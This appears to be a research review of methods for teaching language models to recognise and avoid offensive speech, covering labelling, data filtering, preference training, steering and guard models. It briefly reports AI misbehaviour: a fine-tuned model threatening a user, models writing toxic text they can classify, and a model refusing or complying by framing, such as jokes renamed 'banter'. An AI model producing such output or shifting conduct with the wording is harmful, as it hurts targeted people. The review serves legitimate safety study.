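Suppose that an ordinary collection has equal numbers of posts with and without swearing, and that 80% of the posts with swearing are offensive, compared with 20% of those without. A model that looks only for swearing will be right 80% of the time. By giving a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, it can also reduce its average cross-entropy from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.50, so training will reward the shortcut. In a collection with equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence (offensive or not, with or without swearing), the same model is right half the time and its cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.69. Swearing alone carries no information about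 the label there, so the model can improve only by using the rest of the sentence.

The model may still learn another shortcut. If every hostile sentence in the collection contained "too slow", the model could learn to detect only that phrase. Researchers therefore need pairs that cover many groups, insults and sentence patterns. They also need people to label both versions, because an edit can change more than its author intended. For example, calling a rival team slow is an insult, but replacing the team with tortoises makes the sentence a statement of fact. Dan and colleagues list a related resource, Multilingual HateCheck, which tests for particular classifier errors in ten languages.

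### Labels from people or from models

The cost of human labels limits what researchers can do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about American elections, labour costs restricted human annotation to 1,000 posts, about 1% of the collection. Models can label the rest cheaply, and the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues carefully tests how good model labels are.

The task was to identify hostility towards immigrants. Six German-speaking crowdworkers and two language models judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The researchers then trained small classifiers on the labels and tested them on other comments against the majority verdicts of several people. The table shows results for two of the four classifiers, with GPT-5.2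 as the labelling model. The F1 scores are averages over the two classes.

| Training labels | Reported cost | F1, ModernGBERT | F1, german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The larger set of model labels gave better results than the human labels on every classifier except german-bert, three of the four in total. Qwen 3.5, an openly available model, produced labels about as useful as the human ones.

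The $316 probably overstates the cost of the human training labels. Hakimi and colleagues spread their total of $416 evenly over 5,000 comments, but the 1,200 they set aside for evaluation had three or six annotators each. Dividing the pay and fees for the main round by the number of judgements gives about 4.3 cents per judgement, or $165 for the 3,800 labels. GPT-5.2 is still far cheaper, at about a tenth of a cent per comment.

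The accuracy comparison also disadvantages the human labels. Only one person labelled each training comment, and the annotators often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 in the main round). A classifier trained on these labels learned from individual opinions but was tested on its agreement with a majority. Three human labels per comment might have narrowed the gap, but would have tripled the cost.

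Voting among annotators cancels out many individual mistakes, but a model is more likely to repeat the same mistake across a whole topic. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, apparently because words about borders often appear alongside negative ones. More labels from GPT-5.2 would only reinforce this error. Contrast pairs could help, such as a complaint about queues at a border crossing and a similarly worded complaint about the people in the queue.

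Asking two questions instead of one removed some errors of this kind. When GPT-5.2 answered a single question about hostility, it marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. With two questions, it marked 34%, almost the same share as people did.

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had about the same balance of false alarms and missed hostility as those trained on human labels, but they were more confident when wrong. They gave a probability above 0.9 in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for the human-trained classifiers. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore overlook more mistakes.

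The researchers could find the border-control problem only because people had labelled some of the same comments. Model labels seem a sensible way to enlarge a training set once people have checked them topic by topic, but they are a poor basis for testing. A classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels and then tested against them could score well while making all the same mistakes. Models also cannot easily replace annotators from a targeted group, because they imitated such annotators badly in earlier experiments. The human labels were limited in this respect too, since the six annotators were predominantly White and all lived in Germany.

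### How many people should read each text

If a share q of some population finds a text offensive, and n randomly chosen members label it, the soft label has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n)

The error is largest when opinion is evenly divided (q = 0.5). The table gives its size in that case and the cost of labelling 10,000 texts at 4.3 cents per judgement. Records as detailed as the specimen would cost more.

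| Annotators per text | Standard error | Cost for 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | $1,300 |
| 5 | 0.22 | $2,200 |
| 10 | 0.16 | $4,300 |
| 20 | 0.11 | $8,700 |
| 50 | 0.07 | $21,700 |
| 100 | 0.05 | $43,300 |

Existing datasets are near the top of this table. Those that Zhang and Çöltekin used include a toxicity dataset of about 107,600 texts, most of which had five annotators, and a smaller hate speech dataset with about eleven annotators per text.

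The number of people who need to judge each item depends on what the model should learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on sentence pairs that 100 people had each judged, using soft labels from random subsets of those people. Labels from about 10 people gave at least 87% of the possible improvement in matching the spread of answers. Learning which pairs divided people required labels from between 20 and 50 people. The judgements were about whether one sentence follows from another, so the thresholds for offensive speech may differ.

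A free alternative called label smoothing replaces every firm label with a slightly less firm one, such as 0.9 instead of 1. It worked less well in Kohli's experiments, where the correlation between models' uncertainty and people's disagreement was at most 0.49 with smoothing and 0.64 with real soft labels. Smoothing softens the labels for a blatant insult and a borderline joke equally, so the model can't learn from it which texts are contentious.

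Comparing groups takes even more annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimates that 20 per text are enough to measure polarisation between groups reasonably reliably, and that adding more helps little. This is encouraging for averages over a dataset, but the result for a single text can remain uncertain. In the specimen record, the gap between Eastmoor and elsewhere is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 20, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 80.

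Greater precision also exposes more people to abuse, since halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators. In the main round of the TikTok study, annotators made an average of about 1,100 judgements each in three hours. If the share of hostile comments was the same as in the evaluation set, that included more than 200 hostile comments each. Hakimi and colleagues warned annotators about the content beforehand, let them pause or withdraw without penalty, and paid them £9 an hour however fast they worked. They still acknowledge that long exposure carries documented psychological risks, and give this as a reason to use models for more of the work.

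Recruiting from targeted groups makes the problem worse, because these annotators have to read abuse aimed at them. Researchers can reduce the burden by adding extra annotators only for the texts that need them. An estimate of the share of people who find a post offensive has a smaller standard error with five readers, if the true share is 95%, than with 20 readers if people are evenly split. A project could therefore begin with five annotators per text and add more where they disagree. It should also add more to a random sample of the unanimous texts, since five people will agree by chance about 6% of the time on a text that splits the population evenly.

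### Whether to remove abuse from pretraining text

Labelled collections are tiny compared with the billions of tokens used in pretraining, and developers commonly try to remove all abuse from the pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual and other unsuitable material. Filtering should make a model less abusive, but it may also make the model worse at recognising abuse.

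Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found both effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large collection of web text. To make each filtered version, they removed documents that a classifier scored above a given toxicity threshold. They measured how much toxic text each model produced and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it identified toxicity. The table shows changes relative to training on the unfiltered text.

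| Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 76%, after removing the more toxic documents | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| 61%, after removing still more | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| 92%, after removing the least toxic documents | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Moderate filtering looks like a good tradeoff in this table. The heaviest filter reduced recognition mostly on DynaHate, a collection designed to be difficult for classifiers. The score on its final round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on Social Bias Frames fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Some of the decline may have come from losing 39% of the training text. But removing only the least toxic documents improved recognition, so exposure to toxic text does seem to help.

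Filters also remove text that people would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for web text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. In a larger collection of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only flagged sentences, not all writing that mentions these groups, but they suggest that filtering can leave a model with less to learn from about some minorities.

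Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added abusive text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus text from the anonymous forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

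| Later treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the other model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary web text almost equally well. Strong steering made both worse at this, with a larger drop in the model trained with 4chan data. Once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, its benefit for steering began to shrink.

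Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity mixed up with other concepts, so that suppressing toxicity disturbs them too, and that more examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activity of the 25% model more accurately than from that of the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average.

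Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues agree that more toxic text makes a pretrained model more toxic. Their advice differs mainly because Li and colleagues judge the model after later training, which is the more relevant stage for a chat model. But Li and colleagues' result comes from small models. The models trained on 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, and there was no control group trained on extra clean text instead. Toxicity was scored with Perspective API, so the improvement may be largely a reduction in slurs and insults. A developer who releases the pretrained model publicly would also be releasing a more toxic model.

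Rewriting abusive text is a compromise between keeping it and deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a language model rewrite harmful web pages with an explanation of the harm. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after further fine-tuning on mathematics. Compliance was 38.8% with the original text, 43.8% with only the safest text and 33.6% when the safe text was combined with rewritten pages. Adding refusals and moral lessons reduced it to 20.0%. These figures concern harm in general, so they are indirect evidence about offensive speech.

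In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten pages and refusals entered training. Models trained only on safe text throughout were again the least safe before instruction tuning. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those switched to the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Using the new material from the start produced the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text, which might make recognition easier to teach later.

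Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, worked directly on hate speech. They first trained a small model on hateful posts. While a larger model rewrote each post, their software lowered the probability of words that the small model favoured. It generated several versions and chose the one with the best score:

score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

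The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten posts, so they did not test pretraining from scratch. For GPT2-XL, an old and small model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The best earlier method lowered it to 0.42. The researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to help choose the rewritten posts and to grade the final model, which could exaggerate the improvement. When they skipped the choosing step, the figure still fell to 0.26, so this overlap can explain only part of the improvement.

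The rewritten posts made the models' writing more repetitive, and Shao and colleagues warn that rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional force, which a model needs to recognise implicit offence. The study measured toxicity, fluency and general knowledge, but not whether the models could still tell an offensive post from a harmless one. Developers who rewrite abuse for pretraining would be wise to keep the originals, with their human labels, so that they can teach and test recognition afterwards.

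## Training methods that go beyond refusal

Teaching a model to recognise offensive speech would be more useful if it also changed what the model writes. Some researchers have trained recognition and writing together. Others focus on the model's answers, for example by having it correct its own drafts or by rewarding answers that are both helpful and inoffensive.

### Training recognition and generation together

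*Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same premise as Dönmez and colleagues, that a model must recognise toxic language to avoid generating it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, on texts labelled for toxicity, then measured its recognition and generation of toxic language separately.

| Training | Recognition | Toxicity of generated text |
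|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.315 |
| Predict the text and its label | 0.966 | 0.344 |
| Predict only the label | 0.972 | 0.314 |
| Predict the text and its label, with a penalty for toxic output | 0.959 | 0.288 |

The recognition score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Perspective API scored the generated text from 0 to 1.

Training the model to predict only the label gave the best recognition but left its writing as toxic as before, which suggests that better recognition does not reduce offensive output by itself. Training it to predict the texts as well made its writing more toxic, because many of the texts were abusive. Only the version with a penalty both improved recognition and made the writing less toxic.

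The penalty relies on a classifier that judges whether a finished text is acceptable. A small auxiliary model learns to estimate R, the probability that a text will pass this test once it is complete, from the words written so far. The target probability of each possible next token is then

q(token) ∝ p(token) × R(text so far + token)

Suppose the model has written "My neighbours are" and gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6 and "Portuguese" 0.4. If the finished text would pass with probability 0.2 after "lazy" and 0.9 after "Portuguese", the products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the targets are 25% and 75%. Training minimises

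L = next-token loss + λ × D(p, q)

where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the targets and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of encyclopaedia text and statements about minority groups. The share of toxic sentences it generated fell from 23.0% to 14.2%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 35.1 to 33.9. Removing toxic examples from the fine-tuning data reduced the share only to 21.9%.

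The method depends heavily on the classifier. In the experiment on recognition and generation, Perspective API supplied the labels for the penalty and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Perspective API flags. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor classifier would teach the model superficial shortcuts. For instance, a classifier that reacts mainly to swearing would do little to discourage contempt expressed politely.

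### Critique and revision

A developer can also have the model check its own drafts and then train it on the corrections. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, made this approach well known. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written list of principles, and revised them. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. For reinforcement learning, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons replaced human judgements of harmlessness.

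Training a model on principles fixed in advance reduces the need for human labels, but gives whoever writes the principles a great deal of power over what counts as offensive. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* that this bypasses people's disagreements.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) describes a recent version that does not use a list of principles. Each model first listed words that often appeared in its own toxic writing. When a listed word appeared in a new draft, the model judged whether the draft was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, using the rewritten draft as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

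The test used ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The models first classified statements as toxic or harmless, then continued 4,000 prompts, many of them hostile. A continuation counted as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.5.

| Model | Recognition | Toxic continuations before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.995 | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.993 | 38.3% | 21.5% |
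| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.961 | 37.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.929 | 33.7% | 8.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B classified the statements almost perfectly, yet nearly two fifths of its continuations were toxic. This is strong evidence that a model can recognise offensive speech and still produce it. The models that recognised toxicity best improved least in training. This may be because the researchers used larger training steps for the models that improved more.

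Training a model to write less offensively may also help it recognize offensive speech. After this training, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on a collection of tweets about implicit hate rose from 0.757 to 0.840, but its AUC, another measure of recognition, rose only from 0.689 to 0.709. If the researchers calculated AUC as they apparently did for ToxiGen, it is the average of the model's accuracy on hateful tweets and on harmless ones. Most of the gain in accuracy would then have come from whichever kind was more common, and the model would have become only slightly better at telling them apart.

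The method misses demeaning drafts that contain no listed word, because the model never checks them. The list for Llama 3.1 8B began with "lazy", "stupid" and "threat". Rewriting can also leave the prejudice in place. One example in the rewriting prompt turns a complaint that students are lazy into a suggestion that they need more motivation and support, which is more polite but still condescending. A stereotype about an ethnic group could survive in the same way, and Perspective API would probably give the rewrite a low toxicity score.

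The improvement also carried over poorly to other prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining Llama 3.2 3B reduced its toxic continuations only from 9.2% to 7.3% on ParaDetox, a separate collection of toxic sentences.

Other studies of rewriting and preference training are more encouraging. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) found that language models rewrite hate speech in inoffensive terms about as well as human annotators, so developers can produce many training pairs cheaply. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) trained models on English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the probability of producing at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less, probably because training adjusted under 2% of their parameters. The models' writing also became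 less varied. English pairs are unlikely to teach a model about allusions that only speakers of another language would understand.

### Reasoning over a written policy

A model can work out how a policy applies before it answers, instead of correcting drafts afterwards. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that putting the whole policy into every prompt is slow and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

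OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which the company used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to recall the policy instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the procedure:

1. Developers attach the policy for a category, such as hate speech, to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. They record the model's reasoning and its answer.
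3. A second model, which also has the policy, helps them discard examples with unsafe answers.
4. They remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer.

Reinforcement learning follows. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of the method, with written policies for eight categories of harm. Its training set has only about 1,000 examples, built from reasoning and answers generated for 41,000 harmful instructions.

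Policy reasoning could be useful for offensive speech because a policy can include distinctions that labels leave implicit. For example, a policy can allow users to quote a slur when reporting harassment. A model that considers this rule before answering is more likely to help a user write a complaint.

A model may apply its policy inconsistently. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that asked how to light the material at a distance, citing its policy. A model could likewise refuse a request for "racist jokes" but write similar jokes when the user calls them "banter for a sketch".

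Reasoning that cites a policy doesn't prove that the policy determined the answer. When Chance and Chang added definitions to prompts about reclaimed slurs, the models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces some unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, which suggests that the new reasoning does not fully replace earlier behaviour.

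### Rewarding safe answers

OpenAI built its next method, safe completions, on deliberative alignment and used it for GPT-5. The main change is in the reinforcement learning. Instead of rewarding the model for refusing the right requests, one model scores how well its answer complies with the policy (s) and another scores how helpful the answer is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a user wants a joke about a colleague's foreign accent for a leaving party. The scores below are invented.

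| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that mocks the accent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A joke about the colleague's terrible coffee | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The refusal gets hardly more reward than the mocking joke, so the model learns to find something it can offer. The safety score can also take intermediate values, which suits offensive speech better than a choice between refusing and complying.

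Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using refusal training and the other safe completions. Another model graded their answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on topics including hate speech. The version trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on malicious ones overall, though the researchers report one of the larger safety gains for malicious prompts about hate. It also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4.

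Helpfulness rose partly because the scale gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety education or general guidance a 2. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two versions' averages cover different sets of answers.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. However, they saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, so the evidence on hate comes from a model's grades.

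Safe completions may also work better for requests for dangerous instructions than for requests for insults. A model can make an answer about explosives safer by leaving out the quantities, but leaving details out of an insult seldom makes it harmless. When asked for offensive speech, the model usually has to find another way to meet the user's purpose, as with the joke about coffee.

Yuan and colleagues describe using this reward for answers only on safety-related prompts, although in principle it could also deal with offensive replies to harmless ones. A request for a short biography of Ethan Katz probably wouldn't count as safety-related, so the model might never be penalised for a stereotype in its answer. Extending the reward to a sample of ordinary requests would be an obvious improvement, provided the scoring model could recognise the stereotype.

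Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a preference for more helpful answers that stayed within policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but alters the model's internal activity so that the refusal includes an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Combining several groups' judgements

A single safety score does not show whose judgement it represents. A developer can instead train one reward model for each group of annotators and combine the models' scores. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses three ways of combining them, which amount to taking the mean, the minimum or the product.

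Suppose three groups each rate how acceptable two answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Answer B gets 0.65 from each group.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.65 | A |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.65 | B |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.27 | B |

Averaging the groups' scores assumes that a score of 0.65 means the same in every group and that one group's gain can make up for another's loss. Choosing A raises two groups' scores by 0.25 each and lowers the third's by 0.45, so A has the higher mean because the total gain of 0.50 exceeds the loss. The mean also gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. If the third group made up 13% of the population and the developer weighted the scores accordingly, A's lead would grow, with a weighted mean of 0.81 against 0.65.

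The minimum also assumes that scores are comparable, but it depends only on the least satisfied group's score. B would rank above an answer that scored 1, 1 and 0.64. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but a group that gave everything low scores would decide every comparison. Small groups are also more likely to have the lowest score by chance, because their estimates are noisier.

When the groups' scores are multiplied together, a group can score more harshly than others without changing the ranking, as long as it lowers all its scores by the same factor. But the scale must have a meaningful zero, because a single score of 0 rules an answer out.

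Like letting the targets of speech decide what is offensive, the minimum protects people from jokes at their expense but could block harsh criticism of a religion or a political party. It could also push a model towards bland answers that nobody likes much.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested the minimum rule in training. When most of the preference data came from one group, a single reward model predicted the minority's preferences poorly. The method therefore grouped users with similar preferences, trained a reward model for each group, and then trained the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' scores. This served the minority better than using a single reward model trained on the unbalanced data. The evaluation used only 50 general test prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, so it provides little evidence about offensive speech.

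The minimum score across groups can still miss harm if each group's scores are first averaged over all the test questions. *APPA* (2026) reports an average and a minimum across groups, both calculated this way. A group's average could be high because it likes the model's answers about cooking, even if it finds the answers about its own members insulting. For offensive speech, developers should also check the minimum separately for prompts about each group.

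Ali and colleagues trained models on human ratings of toxicity. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers on gender-related subjects. Raters disagreed about the toxicity and other qualities of most answers. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with direct preference optimisation. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no choice. The first result is a good reason to keep individual ratings, but preserving disagreement may not explain the whole 53%. Keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings for the 1,761 pairs also gave the models about three times as many labels to learn from.

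### Changing a model's internal activations

Steering a model's hidden states, unlike the parameter removal that Orgad and colleagues tested, leaves the model's parameters intact, so an operator can adjust the steering or turn it off.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It uses pairs of toxic and harmless sentences with similar meanings. For each head, it estimates the probability that text would be toxic with a certain pattern of activity in that head and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so the estimate depends on assumptions about other influences, such as the topic.

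They then alter the activity z of the highest-scoring heads:

z′ = z + ασv

Here v is the average activity for harmless sentences minus the average for toxic ones, σ is how much the head's activity varies along that direction, and α sets the strength.

The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used Detoxify, an automatic classifier, to score toxicity from 0 to 1. They report up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than earlier methods, which is a difference in percentage points between two average scores. On ParaDetox, Qwen-7B scored 0.456 without steering, 0.435 with an earlier steering method and 0.381 with CausalDetox. Scores also improved on implicit hate, where Vicuna-7B's fell from 0.228 to 0.195 with the earlier method and to 0.155 with CausalDetox.

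Two people also rated 60 outputs from Llama 3 8B under each condition without knowing which method had produced them. On average, they rated 24.0% of outputs as toxic without steering, 20.3% with the earlier method and 18.4% with CausalDetox. The two steering methods differ by about one output in 60, far too small a difference to show that CausalDetox is better.

Stronger steering reduces toxicity further but soon damages the writing. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on ParaDetox. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and GPT-4o mini rated fluency from 0 to 2.

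| Heads altered | Strength (α) | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The settings with the lowest toxicity score produce barely readable text, and incoherent text is rarely insulting. If toxicity were the only measure, these settings would rank best.

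The damage may occur because, as Li and colleagues suggest, toxicity is mixed up with other concepts. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its greatest overlap with any other feature j:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal language, steering away from toxicity would also push the model strongly towards formal language. In very small models, a feature became less entangled when the training data contained more examples of it. This supports the argument for keeping some toxic text in pretraining, though a feature in such a small model is much simpler than offence.

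CausalDetox can also fine-tune the chosen heads to separate toxicity more clearly from other features. On the ToxiGen part of the test, fine-tuning alone reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 0.250 to 0.220. Adding steering to a version with 36 fine-tuned heads reduced the score to 0.169. All the tests were in English, and Wang and colleagues warn that subtler biases may persist.

A more drastic method tries to erase the model's internal distinction between toxic and harmless text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a small classifier to identify toxic text from the model's hidden states, while training the model to make that classifier fail. On GPT2-small, an old and very small model, this reduced toxicity without much harm to ordinary language modelling. But a model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text internally may also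 be worse at telling users whether a post is offensive, so anyone using this method should test that ability before and after training.

### Guard models

A guard model can block an offensive answer or make the chat model generate a new one. It is trained on labelled texts to predict labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Since it is separate from the chat model, a developer can update it without retraining the chat model, and it keeps working if later training makes the chat model more abusive.

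Fine-tuning can easily make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This version threatened to kill a user for voting, which the original model did not do. It still refused many harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals could have missed the problem. Dan and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language also made a model less safe in other languages.

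Guard models can make many errors when classifying answers. GPT-5's scores in the study by Hu and colleagues imply a precision of about 0.23, so more than three quarters of the answers it flagged were harmless. A specialised guard might do better than GPT-5, which is a general-purpose model, although WildGuard did badly on reclaimed slurs.

Dan and colleagues report that detectors can be less accurate on text that mixes languages or scripts, or spells words in another alphabet. Translating everything into English first lets a platform use a better classifier, but adds translation errors. A guard that misclassifies dialect may also block harmless answers to some communities more often than to others.

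A guard is most useful when it catches what the chat model's training missed. Suppose a model would have written 1,000 offensive answers, and training removed the 700 that the classifier used to reward it could recognise. A guard that caught 70% of the remaining 300 would let 90 through. But a guard trained on the same labels as the classifier might miss exactly the same answers, and then all 300 would get through.

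Testing with those labels would not reveal the problem, because the same 300 answers would count as harmless. A different guard model helps only if its labels differ too. A better safeguard is to have people who did not label the training data, including members of targeted groups, judge a sample of the answers that the guard lets through.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists each method with the failure it addresses. Several of the results come from small or old models, and automatic classifiers produced many of the scores.

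| Method | Failure it addresses | Data it needs | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with a penalty | Better recognition leaves the model's writing unchanged | Labelled texts and a toxicity classifier | Recognition rose from 0.910 to 0.959 and toxicity fell from 0.315 to 0.288 (Meng and colleagues) |
| Critique and revision | The model writes text it could recognise as offensive | The model's own drafts and rewritten versions | Toxic continuations fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) |
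| Policy reasoning | The model reacts to alarming words without considering context | A written policy and examples of reasoning about it | Indirect for offence: safe completions build on it (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Rewards for safe answers | The model can only refuse or comply | A policy and models that score safety and helpfulness | Safer answers to malicious hate prompts in a controlled comparison (Yuan and colleagues) |
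| Rewards from several groups | The majority outvotes the people a text offends | Ratings from enough members of each group | Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, though without testing the minimum rule (Ali and colleagues) |
| Steering | The model continues hostile text in kind | Pairs of toxic and harmless sentences | People called 18.4% of outputs toxic, down from 24.0%, in a sample of 60 (Wang and colleagues) |
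| Guard models | Offensive answers remain after training | Labels on answers, preferably from new annotators | Weak for answers: most of those that GPT-5 flagged in the study by Hu and colleagues were harmless |
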